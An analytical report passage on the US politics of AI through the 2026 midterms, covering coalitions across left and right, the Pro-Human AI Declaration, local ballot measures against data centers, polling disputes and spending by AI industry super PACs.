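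National loyalty can also turn people against AI companies. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Members of both parties objected that this would help a rival. So the rivalry with China can unite Americans over what to sell abroad, even though it divides them over whether to slow AI down.

### Popular causes and few votes

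These arguments may still have little effect on elections, since only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues in the poll Jain reported. In the AI Policy Institute poll Blaze Media described, 76% of voters favored candidates who supported AI regulation, but AI then played hardly any part in the 2024 presidential campaign.

The objection is strongest for the causes that both parties support. If both candidates promise to protect children from chatbots, a voter who cares only about this has no reason to prefer either. "Woke AI" gives voters a clearer choice, but most people angry about it probably vote Republican already, and most people angry about discriminatory software probably vote Democratic already. China may have more effect because it divides people who share the same fear, although the Politico poll did not ask whether anyone would change their vote over it.

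Cultural concerns can still change policy without changing votes. Legislators like to pass popular laws, especially when the only organized opponents are companies that few people trust. In Flores (2026), *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, for example, Catholic policy experts said the encyclical was shaping discussion in Congress and could help produce rules on children's online safety and protections for workers.

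These concerns could also affect elections later if someone organizes the people who hold them. In 1971, the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, called for laws that would allow abortion in some circumstances. By 1980 it supported a constitutional amendment to ban nearly all abortions, and conservative activists were recruiting evangelical Christians into the Republican Party. Churches are useful for organizing because their members already meet every week and trust one another.

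Child safety would become a voting issue much sooner if one party blocked a popular child safety law, which could happen even though both parties support such laws. For example, Republican leaders might attach child protections to a bill overriding state AI laws, and Democrats might vote against the whole bill. Republicans could then tell parents that Democrats had voted against protecting their children, and Democrats could reply that Republicans had tried to cancel stronger state protections.

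## Alliances between left and right, and what strains them

Republican leaders could use child safety as an issue against Democrats only if their own members voted with them, and those members often haven't done so on AI. In December 2025, NBC News' *AI becomes a political wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties* described AI as causing more division within the parties than between them. These splits make alliances possible, because politicians who lose an argument in their own party can look for help in the other.

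### The split in each party

Republicans are split mainly between the tech right and the populist right, conservatives who distrust large corporations, including AI companies. Trump has usually sided with the tech right. In May 2026, the White House was considering tighter rules for powerful models, according to Axios. Bannon and other allies wrote the Humans First letter urging Trump to go ahead. Within days, technology billionaires had persuaded him to back off, as Kahn reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). Bannon conceded to The Daily Signal that supporters of faster development were by far the strongest group on the right, at least on paper.

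Populists have done better when many people had to agree, as when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a federal provision restricting state AI laws. Republicans with more practical concerns helped them. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the provision would have undone a child protection law Texas had just passed. The legislature's session had ended, and it would not hold another regular one for two years.

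Among Democrats, progressives want to confront AI companies, while many centrists want to regulate them without treating them as enemies. In New York, for example, Governor Kathy Hochul and the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez both backed a pause on new data centers but disagreed about how long it should last.

Saunders describes a 65-page statement of the centrist case by Dave Vorland, a former Biden defense official now at Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by technology companies. Vorland argues that Democrats lost working-class voters and young men by attacking the technology industry for four years. In a November 2025 poll by the Democratic pollster David Shor, the seven largest technology companies had an average net favorability of +34, while "Big Tech" was at −2. Voters apparently like the companies they use much more than the category politicians attack. But someone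 can like Google Maps and still want strict rules for Google's AI, so the poll doesn't show that Democrats would lose votes by regulating AI.

### Two ways to describe the conflict

Saunders sorts politicians, donors and policy people into four groups.

| | Critical of AI | Favorable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders, some unions | Chamber of Progress, Gavin Newsom, Alex Bores |
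| Republicans | Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon, Marsha Blackburn | JD Vance, David Sacks, Marc Andreessen, Elon Musk |

Saunders thinks critics in the two parties sound alike but want different things. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, tried to stop technology companies from buying competitors, while Hawley has concentrated on websites' legal immunity and on banning TikTok. That comparison mostly concerns older fights over technology, and on AI the two sides also agree on some policies. Hawley has written bills with Democrats on layoffs, chatbots for children and product liability.

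The map also combines the question of whether AI will do much good with the question of how tightly the government should control it. Bores is on the favorable side even though he sponsored New York's safety law for advanced models. Musk is there too, but he asked for government oversight a few months after Saunders drew the map.

In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier describe the conflict as populism against institutions. They argue that the more common story of humans against machines raises serious moral questions but moves few voters. Trump had made Republicans the populist party and left Democrats to defend established institutions. But he then sided with a wealthy industry by issuing an order against state AI laws, and Sanders and Schneier thought local anger over data centers could split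 his supporters.

Their description explains why Trump's position is awkward for him. It is less useful for predicting who will work together, because AI's critics include both populists and defenders of institutions. Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, are near opposite ends of that scale, yet they signed the same statement on AI in March 2026.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

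That statement came out of a private meeting. The Future of Life Institute invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans in late January, and none knew who else was coming until they walked in (Nguyen, 2026, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*). Church leaders and conservative academics sat with union representatives. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry because one of its directors, Emilia Javorsky, had seen companies come to dominate similar events. Altman and Musk had both endorsed the institute's earlier principles for AI research, which came out of a 2017 conference.

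The institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on March 4. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America signed it, as did the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Individual signers included Bannon, Rice, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

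| Theme | Number of principles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Tests of chatbots' effects on mental health before release |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI |
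| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases |

These add up to 33, although Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34. The extra one may come from the Future of Life Institute's draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which lists a principle on honesty about AI's capabilities twice.

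Even the least popular principle had the support of 94% of those at the meeting. The institute chose the guests, so this is weak evidence about conservatives and progressives in general, but the guests' agreement on criminal penalties for executives is still striking given how much else they disagree about.

They managed it partly by leaving data centers, electricity, copyright, racial bias and China out of the Declaration. Joe Allen, who attended, told Nguyen that people quickly agreed AI alone should not control lethal weapons, but the text covers only weapons of mass destruction. It also leaves open how to achieve many of its goals. For example, it calls for AI's benefits to be "shared broadly", which a socialist could take to mean public ownership and a libertarian could take to mean cheap chatbots.

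Some organizations still hesitated. The Project Liberty Institute signed but wanted more work on the provisions about liability and competition. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed, but the union federation itself did not, and Nguyen's article corrected an early claim that it had. The guest list included staff from the conservative Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, but neither organization signed. The institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, named no sitting member of Congress among the prominent supporters (Hardin, 2026).

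Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' union, wanted the Declaration to put pressure on legislators. She thought they could ignore her union on child safety but would be nervous if other unions and churches joined it. The Future of Life Institute is a charity and can't campaign for candidates, so it ran advertisements in five states, with a budget of up to $8 million. It also found a Republican partner within a week, when Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida agencies to work with it on training crisis counselors and collecting reports of harm from AI.

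Left and right found it harder to campaign together. Humans First, which had signed the Declaration, dropped its left wing in April. Campaigning separately may be sensible for such an alliance. A Republican senator is more likely to listen to an evangelical leader than to a teachers' union, and both can still ask for the same law.

### A planned alliance on surveillance

Progressives and libertarians have a longer record of working together against surveillance. Before the midterms, Greg Casar began planning to renew that alliance if Democrats won the House, according to Axios. He hopes to close legal gaps that let data brokers, companies that sell personal information, collect data on Americans.

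Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, police have generally needed a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company. But an agency can often buy similar data from a broker without one. Until recently, a person had to search through whatever the agency bought, which limited how much of it was useful. AI can search millions of records and pick out everyone who visited a particular church or protest.

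The alliance has come close to changing the law before. In April 2024, the House voted 219 to 199 to ban these purchases, with many members of both parties on each side, but the Senate never voted on the bill. That month, a proposal to require warrants for searching Americans' messages in a foreign intelligence database failed on a 212 to 212 tie. More recently, Republicans in Pennsylvania and West Virginia have joined Democrats on bills against the misuse of personal data by government and industry.

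The partners agree most about the government. Casar also wants to ban surveillance pricing, but a libertarian who thinks the police should need a warrant may still think an airline should be free to charge what it likes. A bill limited to government purchases would therefore probably hold the alliance together better than a general privacy law.

### A march in London

On February 28, 2026, PauseAI and a new British group called Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. About 300 people were there at the peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) put the crowd in the thousands, but even PauseAI claimed only a little over 300. The march was small for London, but PauseAI's protest the previous summer had drawn only a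 few dozen people.

The march tested whether people who fear human extinction from AI could work with people angry about what AI is already doing. It tested cooperation between left and right much less, because its organizers came mostly from AI safety, climate and youth activism.

The two main groups wanted different things. PauseAI demanded that the head of every AI company support a pause "in principle", meaning the company would stop if all the others did and independent auditors could verify this. Pull the Plug, whose founders are a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, wanted citizens' assemblies with the legal power to decide how companies develop AI. Many marchers had other concerns. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators objected to companies copying their work, others worried about how much water data centers use, and a musician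 suggested licensing only legitimate uses of AI.

Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, told the crowd that when so many different people all say "slow down", others should listen. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group later counted the march as a success in building a coalition.

One marcher, who blogs as sayyesdono, disagreed in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, arguing that speeches about how powerful AI would become sounded like the industry's own hype and were a poor basis for a popular movement. Chen similarly argues in *The siren song of AI safety* that, in policy, the language of safety leads to audits and technical tests, which leave companies free to keep taking people's data. A coalition can postpone this disagreement while everyone is asking for a slowdown, but that would be much harder if a government offered safety tests and asked the protesters to stop.

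### A primary in North Carolina

Three days later, a Democratic primary in North Carolina divided AI's critics. Representative Valerie Foushee beat Nida Allam, a progressive county commissioner, by 1,200 votes. Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC backed by Anthropic, had spent about $1.6 million supporting Foushee, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. That was almost three times what Foushee's campaign had raised by mid-February.

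Both candidates wanted to regulate AI. Foushee listed it among her priorities and co-chaired a House Democratic commission on AI and the economy. Allam went further and supported Bernie Sanders's moratorium on data centers. When a developer proposed a data center in Apex, a town in the district, Allam campaigned against it. Foushee also opposed it but thought local leaders should decide.

They disagreed most sharply about money. The American Prospect (2026) reported that hundreds of constituents had signed a letter asking candidates to refuse the AI industry's support, and that Allam agreed. Voters who worry mainly about catastrophic risk might welcome money from a company that supports regulation, while those who worry mainly about corporate power would see the company as choosing its own regulator. Allam took the second view and said after losing that the AI lobby had "just bought its first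 seat in Congress."

The result would have been reversed if 601 voters had switched from Foushee to Allam, so the money may have decided the race, but so may many other things. Allam had received large sums from progressive PACs and had been far ahead in spending before the super PAC stepped in. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in the final days of the campaign, and The Intercept (2026) reports that Allam's last advertisement linked Foushee's supporters to both AI and the war. Some people thought Allam could have won if well-known progressives had campaigned more.

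AI money may not stay acceptable to Democrats. Chris Cooper, a political scientist in North Carolina, told NOTUS that AI money was less toxic among progressives than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. Foushee had already sworn off AIPAC money under pressure. If AI money becomes as toxic, AI safety groups that rely on an AI company's donations will find it harder to work with the left.

### Whether to build a mass movement

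People worried about catastrophic risk disagree about whether to seek allies like these. Leicht made the most detailed case against a mass movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Leicht wrote it shortly before a September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, brought the warning of extinction to a general audience.

Leicht first objects that useful policies keep changing while movements stick to simple demands. A movement formed around stopping AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now have an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people are dying. But people can't see whether the risk of extinction is falling, so they have no shared way to tell when a demand is no longer useful. More popular causes, such as jobs or the environment, could then take over.

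Leicht also thinks organizing can discredit support that already exists. In Leicht's view, the attempt to block state AI laws failed in 2025 partly because senators believed the public's opposition was real, and they could have dismissed it if they had traced it to groups with wealthy funders. A radical movement could similarly damage the reputation of AI safety experts who had nothing to do with it. Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for people with a clear stake, such as artists concerned about copyright or young people campaigning against sexual abuse images.

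The attacks on Humans First support Leicht's warning about funding. But Sacks was already blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" before Humans First existed, so avoiding a movement would not have prevented the accusation.

Others argue that experts can't win without ordinary supporters. Alexander McCoy, the progressive organizer who worked for Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will eventually pass something on AI, and that whoever has organized will shape it. In *The AI safety movement needs normies*, McCoy describes surveillance, job losses and extinction risk as symptoms of the same problem, a few unaccountable companies gaining enormous power. Someone who joins out of concern about a data center might therefore come to care about extinction risk.

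*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* also argues that moderation has already failed. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill requiring safety plans and audits for the largest models, was fairly mild, yet AI companies fought it and Governor Newsom vetoed it. If even a mild bill fails, the argument goes, supporters have little to lose by building pressure for a stronger one. However, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later, so negotiation did achieve something.

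A movement can also be hard to control. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after about two weeks, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and the man police arrested had posted in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht's critics can answer that angry people exist whether or not anyone organizes them, and that a movement gives them something peaceful to do. A movement could plausibly push some people toward violence and steer others away from it, and one attack isn't enough evidence to tell which effect is larger.

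Some people worried about AI risk think they should simply side with the left. Much of the industry has allied itself with Trump, and the left already favors regulating large companies. Unions have millions of members, far more than any AI safety group. If AI starts to cause large job losses, the labor movement will probably lead the response, and safety groups could have more influence over that response by joining early.

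The usual reply is that the most ambitious AI policies need votes from both parties. A treaty with China would require 67 votes if all 100 senators took part, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. Trump will be president until January 2029. If Democrats made AI safety their cause, Republican voters might turn against it, as many seem to have done on climate change. Part of the left also still thinks AI is overhyped.

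Advocates of strict neutrality instead want AI safety groups to avoid every unrelated controversy. Suppose a group takes positions on three other issues and each drives away 30% of its audience. If the objections are independent, about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) will remain. In practice, the same people often object to all three, so the group might keep 70%. But those who left would mostly belong to one party, which would be worse for a group that needs both parties.

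Neutrality also has limits. Climate campaigners appealed to concern for everyone's children, but climate change still became a partisan issue, partly because their proposals threatened particular industries. A group that wants to restrict AI companies will make powerful enemies even if it takes no position on unrelated issues such as abortion. Strict neutrality could also mean staying silent about jobs and data centers, the subjects most likely to bring people to a meeting. The Declaration offers a compromise, since its signers could speak about families and workers without taking sides on immigration or taxes.

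### The case for a pro-AI majority

Supporters of AI also need a coalition that crosses party lines. City Journal, the conservative Manhattan Institute's magazine, argues that public hostility could lead to construction bans and punitive taxes before most people have a chance to benefit. It bases its coalition plan on research by the polling firm Echelon Insights, which sorted Americans into seven "tribes" by their views on technology, energy and finance.

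| Tribe | Share of voters | Net favorability toward AI | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive Deployers | 13% | +84 | Young, mostly male, keen on nearly all new technology |
| Center-Right Abundance | 17% | +56 | Mostly Republican, optimistic about innovation |
| Center-Left Abundance | 12% | −6 | Suburban graduates, generally pro-technology |
| Passive Youth | 18% | Skeptical | Younger, more often female, not firmly opposed |

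The first two tribes make up 30% of voters, and the third brings the total to 42%. Winning a little under half of Passive Youth would then produce a majority without converting any committed opponents.

This arithmetic overstates support by counting every member of a tribe as a supporter. If nobody is undecided, a net favorability of +56 means 78% are favorable and 22% are not. Counted this way, the first three tribes supply at most 12 + 13.3 + 5.6, or about 31% of voters. To reach 50%, the coalition would need another 19 points from the remaining 58% of the electorate, or roughly one person in three. That is possible, but far from where opinion stood in 2026.

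City Journal proposes "diffusionism", the message that government should help put AI into as many hands as possible. It points to studies in which AI helped the weakest workers most. In one, customer support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average, but the gain was 34% for the least experienced and close to zero for the best. On this view, AI lets a person with an idea compete with a large company. Conservatives might like this because it rewards initiative, and liberals because it weakens established firms. City Journal also argues that a country must create wealth before it can redistribute it.

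The studies measured people who kept their jobs and had AI to help them. An employer could respond to the same gains by hiring fewer beginners, and AI agents that do whole tasks may not need a beginner at all. Workers' reactions to AI will depend heavily on whether it helps them in their jobs or takes the place of beginners.

Wider use of AI might win some people over, as trying ChatGPT did in Haslberger and colleagues' experiment, but Americans overall have not come to like AI more as they have used it more.

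A pro-AI majority would also be difficult to mobilize, because the benefits of AI are spread thinly and some of the burdens are concentrated. Someone who saves an hour a week with a chatbot is unlikely to attend a county meeting to defend AI, while a family living next to a planned data center has a strong reason to go. City Journal calls data centers the hardest immediate test and recommends that developers offer communities tangible local benefits. Those benefits would have to be large, because most of a data center's users live elsewhere and can't vote in the county that has to approve it.

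## Data centers and the 2026 US midterm elections

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local questions about data centers, and almost every time they chose to restrict them. Democrats won control of Congress the same day, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) was among the accounts that connected the two results. The local votes are strong evidence of what people in those places want near their homes, but much weaker evidence of why Americans elected Democrats.

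### Why data centers became the target

People who are uneasy about AI can influence whether a data center gets built, though they don't get to vote on whether a company releases a chatbot. A data center's developer usually has to ask a local government to rezone the land or grant a permit. Opponents can therefore fill a county meeting, vote out a council member or, in many places, collect signatures to force a referendum.

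Levy (2026) writes in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* that few people had heard of data centers two years before the election. Five technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on them in the United States in 2026, and they looked for land in rural areas, where conservative ranchers and farmers joined left-leaning environmental groups in opposing the projects. In drought-stricken New Mexico, OpenAI and Oracle are building a $165 billion data center complex called Project Jupiter. An environmental group challenged the permits for the complex's wells, and a Republican candidate for the county commission, a water lawyer from a pecan-farming family, said that farmers feared for their water rights.

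Higher electricity bills are the most common worry about data centers. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports a late October survey by the polling firm TrueDot.ai in which 23% named them as their main concern, ahead of harm from AI (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water use (13%). A utility may have to build power lines and power plants to serve a data center, and regulators decide who pays for them. Suppose they cost $50 million a year and the data center pays $40 million. If 100,000 households cover the rest, each pays another $100 a year. If the data center paid $60 million, the utility could cut each household's bill by $100. Data centers therefore don't have to raise bills, but in a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new one in their area to raise theirs.

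President Trump has defended data centers by saying that "the jobs are enormous" and that the tax payments are too. Building a large site can employ thousands of people, but running it may take only one or two hundred. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups describe "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some participants were unmoved to learn that data centers support Netflix and GPS navigation, since both already worked fine.

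Some of the hostility comes from broader fears about AI and a sense of powerlessness. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the same *Newsweek* panel that voters felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and that they weren't angry about one specific thing AI had done. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians who didn't listen had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves.

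### Opposition before the election

Smith describes a Politico poll in which the share of Americans who opposed having a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January 2026 to half by October. Supporting data center construction slightly helped candidates in January, but by October Americans had become more likely to oppose candidates who supported it.

Voters are more opposed to data centers closer to home. In a Stockton University poll cited by Lundry, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Many people apparently accept that the country needs data centers but don't want them nearby.

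Opposing a data center is also different from opposing AI. In an October CNBC poll described in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI, while 27% wanted them to pause. Yet 40% of them opposed a data center within ten miles of their home, and 29% supported one.

Environmental concern was growing less evenly across the parties. In September, AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase, according to *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026). Some Republicans were also concerned, including Eriech Tapia of northern Virginia,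 who thought data centers helped the United States compete with other countries but worried about how much electricity they used. A campaign about the climate might therefore divide the parties more than one about local land or electricity bills.

New York had also adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centers. That is much milder than the national moratorium Bernie Sanders proposed, which would last until Congress passed a long list of laws. A one-year pause gives a state time to write rules on electricity and water, and politicians can support it without deciding whether they want data centers at all. But developers can wait for it to end or build in another state.

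### The local votes

The number of local votes on data centers grew quickly. In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five measures for the year, in four states. In June, Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted on a permanent ban, and early results suggested it would pass easily (Baustin 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). Ballotpedia counted 41 measures on November 3 alone, and opponents of data centers won 40 of them. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers.

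Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker Lundry built, counts 47 measures, of which opponents won 46. The difference probably comes from what each list includes, since the tracker counts rules written to stop a data center even if the ballot text never mentions one. On this count, about 260,000 people voted, and 73% chose the more restrictive side.

The restrictive side usually did better when the question was more concrete.

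| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Decision on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Planning rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, passed with 87% of the vote. It requires the developer of a very large data center to post a bond before seeking a tax break.

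Ohio had 21 of the measures. In Wilmington, about 80% of voters voted to overturn the city council's rezoning of about 546 acres for data centers, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. Conneaut, Defiance and two other communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In a statewide poll the month before the vote, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

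Opponents' one defeat came in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved large industrial projects. The ballot text did not mention data centers, so some voters may have seen the rule as an obstacle to any new factory.

Republican and Democratic areas voted in much the same way, according to Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor on the *Newsweek* panel. Nationally, the CBS News exit poll also found that majorities of both parties opposed a data center in their community, though opposition was 25 points higher among Democrats (87%) than among Republicans (62%). Among independents, 78% were opposed.

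These places were not a random sample of the country. Many held a vote because residents had already organized or a developer had proposed a project. A county that wanted a data center for the tax revenue had little reason to hold a referendum. The 260,000 votes were also well under 1% of the votes cast nationally. Mamo warned against treating the results as a national mandate, since some places need the investment.

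### A major factor for half of voters, or for 1%

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. But Buchanan told the *Newsweek* panel that in Cygnal's post-election poll, AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes. Both findings can be right because the polls asked different questions.

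People who rate issues one at a time can call all of them major, but people asked for the most important issue can pick only one. Suppose that 56 out of 100 voters consider data centers a major factor, but 53 of those 56 care even more about something else, such as prices or the war in Iran. The same opinions would then produce 56% in a poll that asks for ratings and 3% in a poll that asks for the most important issue.

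Actual polls ranged almost as widely. The table combines results from Lundry, the Cygnal poll, and the October NBC poll cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

| What the poll asked voters to do | Poll | Share naming data centers or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how much candidates' positions influenced their vote | TrueDot, first half of sample | 57% |
| Rate the issue's importance to their vote ("crucial" or "major") | NBC exit poll | 56% |
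| Say whether candidates' positions influenced their vote at all | TrueDot, second half of sample | 33% |
| Rate the issue's importance to their vote ("crucial" only) | AP Voter Poll | About 25% |
| Choose the most important issue in their vote | TrueDot | 3% |
| Choose the most important issue facing the country | NBC, October | 3% |
| Identify what drove their vote | Cygnal | 1% |

TrueDot's two results come from an experiment that randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. People often say an issue influenced their vote when the question assumes that it did. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in making data centers look unimportant,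 but that can't easily explain a difference between two random halves of the same sample.

The 56% in the NBC exit poll is also low compared with the other ratings. Ninety percent called government corruption crucial or major, compared with 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement.

The low figures have problems too, since voters angry about electricity bills can choose "cost of living" instead. Cygnal's option was also AI in general, and a voter could rank that last while still caring about a data center being built nearby. Reason points out that even 3% was a big increase from 2024, when almost nobody would have named data centers.

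Neither kind of question shows whether anyone changed their vote, and the issue can't have helped voters choose between two candidates who both opposed data centers. Several candidates became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, including, according to Mamo, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who lost, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who won.

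Few of Cygnal's respondents based their vote on AI. But when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### How much data centers helped Democrats

Some prominent Democrats campaigned against data centers and won. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio by about five points after calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had reportedly called the issue "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in an August memo. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Greg Abbott in the Texas governor's race, had promised to halt approvals of new data centers in the state. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the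 midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

The message could draw on older grievances, so voters didn't need an opinion on AI to understand it. In a former industrial region of Pennsylvania, the Democratic candidate Paige Cognetti ran an advertisement about big companies that had "taken what they wanted and left us with their mess to clean up" (quoted in Garekar, 2026, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*).

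Democrats also seem to have won more trust on the issue. A Hart Research exit poll gave them a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The advocacy group Climate Power released the poll, and some of that lead probably reflects a general preference for Democrats.

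CBS found that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but this is limited evidence that the issue changed votes, because Democrats were more likely to be opponents already. In an electorate of 40 Democrats, 40 Republicans and 20 independents, the opposition rates from the exit poll imply that about 35 Democrats, 25 Republicans and 16 independents would oppose a local data center. If Democrats and Republicans all voted for their own party and the independents split evenly, about 57% of these opponents would vote Democratic, even if the issue changed no one's vote.

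Other evidence suggests that the issue did little to help Democrats. Before the election, campaign operatives in both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were working poorly. Afterward, Dave Vorland of Chamber of Progress found that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. *Reason*, which reports both findings, suggests that Democrats struggled to stand out because Republicans had turned against data centers too. The Democrats who tried the message may instead have been in harder races.

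Democrats had many other advantages. Edwards-Levy (2026), in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory*, describes their voters as united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most. Lundry calls the midterms an election about affordability, in which data centers were the part of the problem that people could see and vote against. This explanation fits the evidence best. Residents can reject a data center in a local referendum, which they can't do with grocery prices.

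### Two networks of AI money

Most of the AI industry's election money went through two rival networks of super PACs, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. One of the networks, Public First, is unrelated in purpose to the London polling company of the same name.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation under one national set of rules that would override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
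| Major donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) is the main source for the donors and aims. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) is the source for Amodei's gift, and it also reports that Anthropic donated to the network's nonprofit on the condition that the money not go toward elections. Even with such a condition, a gift that pays for a group's other work can free up other donors' money for campaigning.

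Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Many accounts of the election instead give a figure of $250 million, which includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that, in the competitive races called by the next morning, the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing total was crypto money spent against Brown in Ohio. Because Brown campaigned against data centers, people could easily mistake his victory for a defeat of AI money.

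AI groups concentrated their spending on primaries. Sledge found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for limits on corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and AI.

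A less dramatic explanation for at least some of this pattern is that the primary effectively decides who wins a safe seat, and relatively few people vote in it. After the primary, spending on the near-certain winner can earn some goodwill from a future member of Congress. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

### The two biggest contests

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

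Leading the Future defeated its target, Bores, but the candidate who won is not an opponent of AI safety rules. Public First, which backed Bores, lost despite spending almost twice as much. If the aim was to scare other legislators away from writing AI laws, the result was mixed, because a legislator who follows Bores's example may face millions of dollars in attack ads but may also attract even more money in support.

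The biggest bet on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future supported the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million and White puts it at nearly $4.1 million, including money for her primary runoff. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," won the election.

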